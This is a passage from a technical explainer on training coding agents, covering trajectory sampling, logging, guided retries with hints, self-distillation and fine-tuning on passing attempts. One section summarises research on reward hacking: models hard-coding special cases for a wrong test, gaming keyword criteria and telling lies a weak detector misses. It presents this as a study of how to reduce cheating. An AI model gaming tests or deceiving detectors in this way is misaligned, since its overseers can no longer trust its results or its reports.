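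The developer also needs to cap the number of attempts per task, since the agent will never solve some tasks. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used about 272 GPU-hours on four rounds of sampling from a teacher and notes that the extra rounds add nothing on tasks the teacher never solves. *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents, makes five attempts per task, retries each failed attempt up to three times, and keeps the tasks that still fail for online reinforcement learning. A software task that reaches the cap without a pass may have faulty tests.

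### Temperature

A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly sampling favors the high scores:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so 16 attempts are nearly identical and the arithmetic above no longer applies. A higher temperature produces more varied attempts but also more mistakes.

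A temperature of 1.0 is common. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) combines it with a top-p of 0.95, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, which together make up 95% of the probability. Excluding unlikely tokens matters more in long attempts. If one token in 10,000 is a serious mistake, about 86% of attempts with 20,000 tokens will contain at least one, though an agent can often recover.

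Sampling exactly from the policy requires a temperature of 1.0 and no cutoff. Other settings make the data slightly off-policy, which is usually a minor problem. Copying a temperature meant for evaluation is a bigger mistake, because evaluation aims for a high score on a single attempt. *SWE-Master*, for example, used 0.7 for evaluation and 1.0 for sampling in online training. A trial on a few dozen tasks can show which setting gives the most tasks with mixed outcomes.

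### Step limits and lost endings

Every attempt needs a limit on steps, tokens and time. In *SWE-Master*, most solved attempts took 20 to 60 turns, and only about 5% ran past 100 turns or 80,000 tokens.

An agent that reaches the limit may still have solved the task. When *SWE-Master* later moved to online training, about 20% of early attempts ran out of budget without submitting anything, often because the agent kept writing and rerunning its own tests. *SWE-Master* graded the code these attempts left behind and found that 24.3% of them had fixed the issue. By that count, nearly 5% of all the early attempts were correct fixes that would have scored 0.

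The sampler should therefore grade the final code whether or not the agent submits it, and record why the attempt stopped. Song, Huang and colleagues gave unsubmitted fixes half the normal reward. In offline preference training, it's simplest to leave these fixes out. Using them as rejected examples would penalize a correct fix, and using them as chosen examples would teach the agent to keep checking until time runs out. Attempts that end because a container crashed should also be left out, since they aren't evidence about the policy.

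The training context is a separate limit, and it can be shorter than the attempts. Suppose an agent reads files for 40 steps, makes an edit that fails the tests, then corrects it at step 55 and passes. If only the first 50 steps fit into the training context, the model learns to imitate the exploration and the wrong edit, labeled as passing, but not the correction. Cutting from the beginning instead keeps the correction but can remove the code and error message that explain it. With DPO, if a passing and a failing attempt differ in quality only in the part that was cut, the loss compares two stretches of work that didn't decide the outcome.

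*SERA* (2026), which trained a coding agent with a 32,000-token context, preferred trajectories that fit and truncated longer ones only if at least 88% of their steps fit. A 50-step trajectory could therefore lose at most its last six steps. Discarding long trajectories avoids truncation but biases the data towards easy tasks. *QUEST* instead split them into shorter sessions, which allowed training on trajectories of more than 200,000 tokens with 16 GPUs. To split trajectories properly, the developer needs to know what was in the model's context at each step.

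### What to record

A scaffold's session log may not show the exact prompts sent to the model. When a conversation gets long, many scaffolds replace the early part with a summary, while the log still holds the full history. Training on the log would then teach the model to respond to a prompt it never received. *Roller* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that captures the requests actually sent to the model. After each summary, the system starts a new training example from the real prompt and avoids training twice on any output that the prompt repeats.

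They also checked 196 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning setting, and found eight in which the captured evidence contradicted the requested setting. In one, the developer asked for low reasoning effort, but all three requests specified high. The agent passed the task anyway, so the grade didn't reveal the error.

A useful record of an attempt includes:

- **The exact tokens** the model received and produced, with their probabilities if available. Text alone can mislead, because the template that formats a conversation may change it. Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScout*, had to modify Qwen3's template because it deleted the tags that mark off reasoning in earlier turns, so a later prompt no longer began with exactly the text of the steps before it.
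- **The tool definitions and every tool result**, including errors and timeouts.
- **The settings**: model checkpoint, scaffold version, container image, temperature, limits and random seed. A seed rarely reproduces a whole attempt, since server load and tool timing also vary, but it helps in tracing duplicates.
- **The final code, the result of each test and the reason for stopping.** With these, the developer can correct a faulty grader and rescore old attempts without running the agent again, as the *Roller* team did with 71 patches.

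*Roller* stores each attempt's grade separately from the decision to train on it. An attempt can pass and still be unusable, for example because its prompt is missing.

### The agent's own attempts or a stronger model's

The developer can sample trajectories from the agent itself or from a stronger model. The agent's own attempts are on-policy, contain the mistakes it makes, and require no outside model. However, they provide no successful examples for tasks the agent never solves. *CodeScout* trains agents to find the parts of a project that need editing. Its smallest base model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored near zero. Sutawika and colleagues ran their trained 14-billion-parameter model on 7,700 tasks and fine-tuned the small model on the roughly 4,000 perfect trajectories before starting reinforcement learning.

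*Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou et al., 2026) applies the teacher-based approach on a large scale, using the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 to produce training data for Qwen3.5-9B. In each of three scaffolds, Kimi K3 attempted the same 53,000 tasks built from pull requests, including 3,000 that each chained five tasks together.

| Scaffold | Passing trajectories | Yield per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,159 | 26.7 |
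| Codex | 13,583 | 25.6 |
| OpenClaw | 13,078 | 24.7 |
| All three | 40,820 | 77.0 |

The yields are success rates only if the teacher made one attempt per task in each scaffold, which the paper doesn't specify. In that case, about 26% of 159,000 attempts passed. The total also counts a task once for each scaffold in which the teacher solved it, up to three times. And because the containers had internet access and the pull requests were public, the teacher may have found the real change online in some of the passing attempts.

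Fine-tuning on these trajectories raised the small model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 43.8% to 58.4%, and online reinforcement learning then raised it to 77.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, most of the gain came from fine-tuning on the teacher's data, which raised the score from 27.3% to 49.7%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.2%.

The agent that solves the most tasks isn't necessarily the best source of training trajectories. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao et al., 2026) collected 8,100 passing trajectories from each of four teachers on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its trajectories scored 15.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%, but its student scored 20.6%. The gap between the two students is between four and five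 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, though the 8-billion-parameter students showed the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues think DeepSeek was a better teacher because it inspected files before editing them, which made the reasons for its edits visible. When they removed those inspection steps from the training data, the larger student's score fell to 17.2%, compared with 19.1% when they removed the same number of steps at random.

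In *SERA*, a cheaper teacher model worked as well as a stronger one until the dataset became large. Companies that sell access to their models often hide the models' full reasoning, so the student can't imitate it.

### How closely the data should follow the student

However good the teacher is, its trajectories cover only the situations it got into, while the student will face situations created by its own decisions (*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, 2026).

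*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, October 2026) tests how much of the training context should come from the student. The context for each next-token prediction includes the history of earlier steps and the part of the current action already written. Either part can come from the teacher (T) or the student (S), which gives four combinations. In ST, for example, the student produces the history and the teacher writes the current action. In all four, the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

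The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with written guidance that the student couldn't see, so the two had equal underlying ability. The experiment covered three models and four environments, with eight rounds of training and fresh student data after each round. These are the success rates for Qwen3-14B:

| Training data (history, action) | ToolQA (%) | OfficeBench (%) | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
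|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial student) | 19.8 | 7.8 | 42.3 | 9.1 |
| TT: teacher, teacher | 84.9 | 75.2 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| ST: student, teacher | 85.2 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| TS: teacher, student | 84.3 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| SS: student, student | 79.1 | 70.9 | 67.8 | 67.9 |

Across all models and environments, ST had the highest success rate in 10 of 12 cases and SS had the lowest in all 12. ST's lead over TT is often small, and each result comes from one trained student, so individual differences may be noise. The poor results for SS are less likely to be noise because they are consistent.

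The likely reason is that student histories contain more mistakes to correct. Between 83% and 85% of ST examples had an unresolved earlier error, compared with 14% to 19% of TT examples. But the teacher also needs to control enough of the action to correct them. For Qwen3-14B, 83.8% of the teacher's actions were appropriate when it wrote the whole action, compared with 60.2% when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's operation.

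SS data still helped as part of a mixture. For Qwen3-14B, an equal mix of all four data types beat ST alone by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Moving most of the SS data to the second half of training raised final validation scores by another 2.0 to 2.9 points.

These results don't show that an agent learns badly from its own passing trajectories, because in SS the student copied the teacher's predictions along its own text and no grader selected the successful attempts. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* describes the method closest to ST with a grader. A teacher takes over partway through the student's attempt, and if the result passes, the student's part is kept as context and only the teacher's continuation is used for training.

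### Where the gain came from

Many developers mix both sources, as Da and colleagues did in *Agent-RLVR*. This can be a good way to build an agent, but a higher final score then doesn't show whether the model became more reliable at what it could already do or copied skills from the stronger model.

To separate them, the developer would have to do three training runs, on the agent's trajectories alone, the teacher's alone and the mixture, with the same tasks and number of trajectories in each. Even the first run isn't purely self-training if a teacher wrote hints for the agent. Gao and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, but larger models, including GPT-5.4, helped write the guidance.

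## Adding guidance to failed attempts

Extra sampling yields few passes on tasks that the agent almost never solves, but some of these tasks cover what it has yet to learn. Guidance can produce passes on them by giving the agent information that it won't have when deployed.

This method is based on STaR, which gave the model the correct answer as a hint. A coding agent shown the whole fix would have little to do but copy it, so its hint has to be partial.

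### Three kinds of hint

In *Agent-RLVR*, the teacher model writes three kinds of guidance after a failed attempt. A plan suggests steps or identifies the main problem. Environment feedback explains what went wrong. Environment interaction, despite its name, gives only the location of the code to change, usually a file path with a function name or line number.

The teacher doesn't have to solve the task. The prompt that Da and colleagues published gives the teacher the repository's name, the issue, the reference fix and the stack trace from the failed attempt (the error message and the chain of function calls that led to it). The teacher's instructions are to write one or two sentences each for the plan and the feedback.

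Suppose an invoicing library has a bug in its spreadsheet export. A user reports that exports from German accounts have an extra column. The cause is that the library writes 12.50 as "12,50" for German readers, and the export format treats the comma as a column break. On its first attempt, the agent puts quotation marks around every field. That fixes the German export but breaks an existing test of the English one. The teacher might then write:

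- **Plan:** Numbers in exported files should have the same format whatever the account's language. Separate the formatting of numbers for display from their formatting for export.
- **Environment feedback:** The patch put quotation marks around every field, and a test that compares English exports character by character now fails. Change only how amounts are written.
- **Environment interaction:** `invoices/formatting.py`, function `format_amount`.

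The scaffold adds this hint to its usual prompts, and the agent starts again from the original code. The retry prompt includes an instruction to use the hint but explain its thinking "as if you did not have access to the hint". This time the agent opens `formatting.py`, writes that the number format looks like the cause, adds an export format and passes the hidden tests.

### How many more attempts pass

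In a round of one attempt at each of the 817 tasks, an average of 138 attempts passed without guidance (16.9%) and 165 passed with it (20.3%). The share of attempts that produced no patch fell from 8.7% to 7.2%. Because these figures are averages over repeated attempts, they don't show how many tasks got their first pass because of guidance, which is the number that matters most for training.

The gain is small given that the teacher had seen the reference fix and could tell the agent where to edit. Four out of five guided attempts still failed. Because the teacher also saw the errors from the failed attempt, some of the extra passes may come from leaked test requirements instead of better fixes.

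Advice during the attempt may help more than one hint at the start. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a second model as a critic, which read a coding agent's work every 5 or 10 steps and commented on its mistakes and direction without suggesting specific commands or code. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 8.8% to 26.8%, although the critic never saw a reference fix. The agent and scaffold differ from those in *Agent-RLVR*, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

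Gandhi and colleagues also trained small critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters, which raised the scores of six coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 points. The critic keeps running when the agent is in use, so every task requires a second model. With Claude as the critic, the average cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28.

### The model has to act without the hint

*Agent-RLVR* removes the guidance after data collection, which causes the main difficulty with guided attempts. In the invoicing example, the agent opened `formatting.py` straight away because the hint named it. Without the hint, that step is a lucky guess. A model that imitates it doesn't learn how to find the right file and may learn to pick a plausible one without searching.

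Da and colleagues saw signs of this problem. A model fine-tuned on both guided and unguided passing attempts scored 16.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while one fine-tuned only on unguided passing attempts scored 20.8%. They suspect that the first model overfitted to the guidance prompt. They therefore left guided attempts out of supervised fine-tuning and used them only for DPO, where guidance improved the final score.

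Let $x$ be the original prompt and $g(x)$ the same prompt with guidance added. The agent samples its attempt under $g(x)$, and the developer has to decide whether to train the agent on that attempt under $x$ or $g(x)$.

Training under $g(x)$ keeps the data on-policy, but it improves the model's performance with a hint, which nobody will measure. It helps in use only if the improvement carries over to $x$. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, give a toy example where it doesn't. A model chooses between a shortcut, which always works with the hint and never without it, and a robust method, which works with probability $\beta$ either way. If it picks the shortcut with probability $\theta$, its success rates are

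$$J_{\text{guided}}(\theta) = \theta + (1-\theta)\beta, \qquad J_{\text{original}}(\theta) = (1-\theta)\beta.$$

Training under the guided prompt pushes $\theta$ to 1. The model then passes every time in training and never in use.

Training under $x$ means deleting the hint and treating the attempt as if the model had produced it unaided. STaR does this, and so does *Agent-RLVR* in its preference pairs, which store each guided attempt with the original task. The prompt is now the right one, but the text is off-policy. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the model imitate steps it had no basis for taking without the hint. In preference pairs, if every chosen attempt had a hint and every rejected one didn't, the model can also lower the DPO loss by learning to recognize signs of the hint, such as very little searching.

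Online training can break down if it treats guided attempts as unguided. When Agrawal and colleagues did this with GRPO, the updates grew abnormally large early in training and the reward eventually collapsed. Excluding the hint's tokens from the loss doesn't solve this, because the hint has already influenced everything the model wrote after it.

### Correcting for the hint

The remaining option is to train under $x$ but weight each attempt $y$ by how likely it was without the hint:

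$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid g(x))}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the attempt and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. The weight is near 1 for an attempt the model could easily have produced without the hint and near 0 for one that copies the hint.

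The average weights follow from the pass rates. Let the model pass with probability $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, and write $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ for the probabilities of an attempt under the two prompts. Before the first update, when $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same, the average weight of a passing guided attempt is

$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid \text{pass}] = \sum_{y \text{ passes}} \frac{Q(y)}{q} \cdot \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = \frac{p}{q},$$

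and for failing attempts it is $(1-p)/(1-q)$. If a hint raises the pass rate from 2% to 50%, passing attempts get an average weight of 0.04 and failing ones 1.96. The correction therefore gives little credit for passing with help and penalizes failing despite it.

In this example, guidance produces 25 times as many passes, but each has one twenty-fifth the weight, so the total credit for passing is the same as without guidance. Guidance helps by spreading that credit more evenly across groups. At the unguided pass rate of 2%, 72% of groups of 16 attempts contain no pass and give GRPO no training signal, whereas at the guided rate of 50%, almost every group contains at least one. But if the model can't solve a task without the hint, $p$ is 0 and so is the weight of every pass.

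The actual algorithm, OC-GRPO, is more lenient than this because it weights each token separately. If each token in a 1,000-token solution is 1% less likely without the hint, the whole solution would get a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, but each token gets a weight of 0.99. Token-level weights are the only practical choice for agents, whose attempts can run to tens of thousands of tokens. However, the proof that the correction recovers the original objective applies only to whole-response weights.

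### Results on problems the model had never solved

Agrawal and colleagues tested OC-GRPO on 595 maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times out of 64. As a hint, they gave the model the opening part of a reference solution. For each problem, they tried the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all of the solution, stopping at the shortest part that produced at least one pass in eight attempts. Short hints are preferable because the weights can vary more as the hint gets longer, which makes training less stable.

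They compared OC-GRPO with their own versions of three earlier methods, PrefixRL, BREAD and POPE, all of which train the model with the guidance still in place. They also repeated the experiment on two smaller models, each with its own set of unsolved problems. The scores are average pass@1 on three outside maths benchmarks:

| Training method | 7B model (%) | 3B model (%) | 1.5B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
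| None (base model) | 26.8 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| GRPO without guidance | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| OC-GRPO | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

OC-GRPO scored highest at every model size, but its lead over POPE was only 1.2 to 1.5 points, and the results for the two smaller models come from single runs. On the 595 training problems, OC-GRPO raised the 7B model's pass@1 from 0.7% to 6.2%, and POPE raised it to 6.8%. So training under the guided prompt can work reasonably well, and most of the gain over unguided GRPO came from using guidance at all.

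Written hints, which are closer to what a coding agent would receive, gave weaker results. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 7B model scored 28.3% with unguided GRPO and 28.0% with OC-GRPO when the hint level for each problem was fixed before training. The score was 29.7% when the algorithm chose the level during training, and only for problems on which every unguided attempt had just failed. Hints from a stronger model did no better, at 29.3%.

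Another approach is to train under both the hinted and the original prompt. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave a model hints that only named a technique, such as "Pythagorean theorem". GPT-4o-mini wrote two hints for each problem without having to solve it, and about half the attempts received no hint. The loss has one term that rewards success under the hinted prompt and another that makes successful attempts more likely, and unsuccessful ones less likely, under the original prompt.

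With 8 attempts per problem, this method reached an average pass@1 of 48.9% on five maths benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO scored 45.4% with 8 attempts and 48.7% with 32. Randomly chosen hints worked better than those ranked most useful, so Lee and colleagues conclude that hints help mainly by making the attempts more varied. A hint that only names a technique also leaves the model to work out the solution, which should leave less mismatch to correct.

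Neither paper tested multi-step agents or offline training, but the correction suggests a check for offline data that needs no new sampling. A developer can compute the probability of each step in a guided attempt with and without the hint. A large drop without the hint at one step, such as opening a file, would show that the step depended on the hint. The developer could then discard the attempt, or keep the step as context and train only on what follows.

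### Self-distillation

The mismatch arises because the guided model writes the attempt. Self-distillation avoids this by having the model write the attempt without guidance and using the guided model only to assess it. The same model is both the student, which receives only the task, and the teacher, which also receives privileged information such as an error message or a correct solution. The teacher computes which token it would have produced at each point in the student's attempt.

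In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). For an attempt $y$ and feedback $f$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to token $t$. Each update moves only the student's side. In one example, the student has to list the numbers up to $n$ and writes a Python range that ends at `n + 1`. After the feedback "Don't include n", the teacher disagrees mainly with the tokens that set the end of the range, so those are the ones that change. GRPO would have penalized every token in the answer equally.

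They trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, using error messages and any correct solutions the model had found itself as feedback:

| Training method | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the guided model's passing attempts | 42.7 |
| SDPO | 48.8 |

The method in the third row is essentially the guided retry followed by rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It did about as well as GRPO, but it scored six points lower than SDPO and needed twice as many samples. All the methods trained on the problems they were later scored on, with half the tests visible during training, so the scores don't measure how well the models handle new problems. On science questions and tool calls, where the test questions were new, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%.

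Hübotter and colleagues also compared types of feedback. Error messages alone gave a final accuracy of 39.9%, a correct solution alone gave 42.6%, and both together gave 48.3%. Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher tended to stick to the approach in that attempt. This supports starting guided retries from scratch, as *Agent-RLVR* does.

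### Leakage and instability

Self-distillation has a similar mismatch, because a teacher that has seen the solution is confident at points where the student has no reason to be. If the student copies that confidence, information about the answer leaks into its predictions, and it can learn to assert conclusions it should have worked out. *H²SD* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identifies this leakage and unstable training as the main risks of matching the teacher directly. In its experiments, a method that did so lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on Calcudoku, an arithmetic puzzle, from 15.7% to 0.8%, although it improved results on some other puzzles.

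SDPO became unstable when the teacher changed at the same rate as the student. That version reached 36.1% on the programming problems before its training diverged, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and 49% to 51% for teachers that changed slowly. The method also requires a model that can use feedback well, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

When an attempt fails, Cai and colleagues train the student to match a frozen teacher that is given a hint with the main steps and the answer. When an attempt passes, the reward makes its tokens more likely, and the teacher only adjusts by how much. Averaged over two models and four types of puzzle and maths problem, accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 31.9% for GRPO. Most of the gain came from Sudoku and a maze puzzle. On maths, the lead over GRPO was less than one point for both models.

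Swapping the two treatments produced scores below the untrained model's on all three puzzle types. So it matters a great deal where the teacher's predictions are applied, even when the hints are the same.

The type of hint also mattered. On Sudoku, the larger model scored 19.3% before training. After training, it scored 19.5% when the teacher saw a program's list of errors, 20.9% with the final answer, 46.4% with another correct attempt by the model and 62.5% with the worked hint. An even larger model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the worked hints, so part of that last gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

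All these experiments used single replies. The most relevant evidence for multi-step agents is the comparison by Gao, Zou and Marttinen. In that comparison, training on text written entirely by the student, as SDPO does, performed worst. It's therefore too early to replace guided retries with self-distillation for coding agents.

### Side effects of changing the prompt

Removing the hint before training can also teach the model things that no grader checks. Developers sometimes use this effect deliberately in context distillation. A model answers with a helpful instruction in its prompt, then trains on those answers with the instruction removed, so that it behaves as if the instruction were still there. A guided retry does the same with a hint, so the model may learn whatever attitude the hint encouraged.

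*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz et al., 2025) found that when the sampling and training prompts differ in how much they tolerate cheating, training can make the model cheat more or less, depending on which prompt is more permissive.

The harmful direction came from an earlier experiment by members of the same team. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the wrong one. The model wrote such special cases 28% of the time, a form of reward hacking (earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). The team sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only the honest ones, filtering first with a model as judge and then by hand, which left 146 examples.

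They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the system prompt and another without it. On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the prompt cheated less than before training. The copy trained without it cheated more, even though every solution in its training data was honest.

Readers of the experiment pointed out that the reasoning in the examples was more suspicious than the code. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the faulty test, then wrote the correct function. When a reader asked for a random sample, the team judged two of the ten examples to be as suspicious as the published cases, one borderline and seven innocent.

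This objection explains the result more than it undermines it. The team believes training reinforced the habit of thinking about how to satisfy the tests. The same data also made other models cheat more than training with the prompt did, so the effect isn't just a hidden statistical quirk of GPT-4o-mini's text. But two of those models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, cheated a lot to begin with and cheated less after either kind of training. Training on the code without the reasoning would be a good test of the explanation, and the team agreed it was worth doing. They doubt that this mechanism is why leading models cheat today.

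For the reverse swap, Azarbal and colleagues sampled under prompts that discouraged misbehavior, or neutral ones, and trained under more permissive ones. They tried this in three settings where the reward favored bad behavior:

- **Gameable criteria.** GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request and trained on the one that scored best on an easily gamed measure, such as the use of certain keywords. With the same prompt for sampling and training, gaming increased, even if that prompt discouraged it. When the training prompt invited the model to overfit to the criteria, gaming fell below its original level.
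- **A wrong test.** The same model trained on the coding solutions that passed the most visible tests, including a wrong one. The swap reduced the learning of solutions written to satisfy the wrong test.
- **A weak lie detector.** Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO on a reward that favored lies which a detector missed. The detector caught 70% of lies. All four prompt swaps led to higher true reward, which gives no credit for deceptive answers, than ordinary training did.

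The swap has drawbacks. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut the deception rate from 11.2% to 4.4%, while training with the swap cut it only to 6.0%. The model also became slightly worse at following instructions in some tests, perhaps because it had trained on answers that ignored the prompt. The effect may weaken in longer training runs.

The first two settings are close to the offline loop for coding agents because they sample many attempts, keep the best and fine-tune on them. *Agent-RLVR* didn't test for these side effects, but its feedback, when written from a test's error message, can direct the agent towards satisfying that test. Its instruction to reason as if there were no hint also encourages the agent to invent a reason for opening the right file, and a model may then learn to imitate the invented reason along with the fix.

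A developer can reduce the first risk by writing hints about what the program should do instead of what the tests expect. The developer can also tell the model in the retry prompt to write a general solution and never hard-code test cases, then remove that instruction before training. This makes the training prompt more permissive than the retry prompt, a difference that reduced cheating in these experiments.

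## Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories that pass

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on the passing trajectories, and it uses the same loss function whether the agent or a stronger teacher generated them.

### The loss and the mask

The developer lays out each trajectory as one long sequence of tokens $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ after the task description $u$, with the model's outputs and the tool results in their original order. If $N_+$ trajectories passed, the loss is

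$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N_+} \sum_{i \,:\, R_i = 1} \; \sum_{l} m_{i,l} \, \log \pi_\theta(z_{i,l} \mid u_i, z_{i,<l}).$$

The mask $m_{i,l}$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote, including its reasoning, and 0 for tokens from a tool. Lowering the loss makes each of the model's own tokens more probable, given everything before it.

Tool results stay in the context because the next action depends on them. Suppose the agent searches a project for `format_amount`, gets 200 lines back and opens one of the files they mention. The model is trained on the search command and the choice of file, but the mask excludes the 200 lines. Without the mask, much of the training would go into predicting file contents and test logs, and the model might learn to invent tool results instead of waiting for real ones. The mask is standard practice in agent training. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025)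 use it in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* but don't test training without it.

### When imitation is a policy gradient

STaR's link between imitation and reinforcement learning becomes exact under narrow conditions. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, give a short proof. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and its gradient is the average of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over attempts $y$ sampled from the current model. With $N$ fresh attempts and rewards of 0 and 1, the failures drop out of the sum:

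$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta J} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = -\frac{N_+}{N} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

If 200 of 1,000 attempts pass, the policy gradient points in the same direction as the supervised gradient but is one fifth as long, so changing the learning rate cancels the difference.

Most policy-gradient methods also subtract a baseline from the reward, which gives failures a negative weight. When the samples come from the current policy, this makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

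The equality breaks after the first update, because the attempts then come from an older model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. A correct policy gradient would multiply each attempt by $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, the same kind of weight that corrects for hints, and supervised fine-tuning leaves this out. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it still maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the derivation, which needs only the fact that $v \ge 1 + \log v$ for any positive $v$:

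$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[R(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)\right].$$

Only $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ on the right depends on the weights being trained, and maximizing it over passing attempts is supervised fine-tuning. The two sides are equal before the model changes, and the gap between them grows as it does. If a passing attempt becomes ten times as likely, its ratio is 10 but the bound is only 3.3. If it becomes a hundred times less likely, the ratio falls to 0.01 and the bound to −3.6. Supervised fine-tuning therefore discourages the model from losing any passing route in the data, whereas reinforcement learning would let one disappear if another worked as well.

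Repeated epochs widen this gap gradually, and it is present from the start when the samples come from earlier rounds or a teacher. Qin and Springenberg put importance weights back into the loss, which tightens the bound, and report results competitive with more advanced reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Fine-tuning on passing trajectories is fairly safe even when the data is old. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that the objective has an upper limit when failures are left out, because a trajectory's probability can't exceed 1. A loss that simply pushes down the probability of a fixed set of failures has no such limit and can ruin the model.

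### How many passes to keep per task

Suppose the agent attempts each of two tasks 16 times, passing one on 80% of attempts and the other on 5%. On average, the easy task contributes 12.8 passing trajectories and the hard one 0.8, so the easy task has sixteen times the weight. If the developer keeps at most one pass per task, the easy task almost always contributes a trajectory and the hard one does so 56% of the time.

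A cap also breaks the match with the ordinary policy gradient, but it replaces it with something sensible. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging over a task's passing attempts, instead of all its attempts, gives an unbiased estimate of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k} \, \nabla_\theta \, \text{pass@}k.$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches the gradient of the log pass rate, which is the ordinary gradient divided by the pass rate, so hard tasks get more weight. With fresh samples, keeping one randomly chosen pass per task has the same effect on average. In online training, the method beat GRPO on every model and task in the paper.

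Developers keep between one and three passes per task. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-smith*, a collection of 50,000 tasks made mostly by planting bugs in working code. They found that tasks their teacher model solved repeatedly made the student worse, so they kept at most three passes per task, which cut the dataset from 6,457 trajectories to 5,016. Pan and colleagues kept at most two per task in one of their SWE-Gym experiments. This made training faster and gave slightly better results than the full dataset.

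When several attempts at a task pass, the choice of which to keep also matters. Pan and colleagues preferred the attempts with the fewest turns. Corrêa and colleagues kept the shortest plan for each task, and got worse results when they kept several or broke ties at random. *From Patches to Trajectories* notes that whole passing trajectories bring their detours and redundant observations into the training data. Picking the shortest is an easy way to remove some of these, but it departs further from the policy gradient by adding a preference for short attempts.

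Capping the number of trajectories per task can hurt performance when the dataset is small. Pan and colleagues also tried keeping one trajectory per task from a set of 491, which left 294. Capped and uncapped data performed about the same at equal sizes, but the full set of 491 did better than the 294. Near-identical attempts are still worth removing, since a second copy adds weight without new information, but different solutions to the same task are worth keeping until easy tasks start to dominate the dataset.

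### Epochs and learning rate

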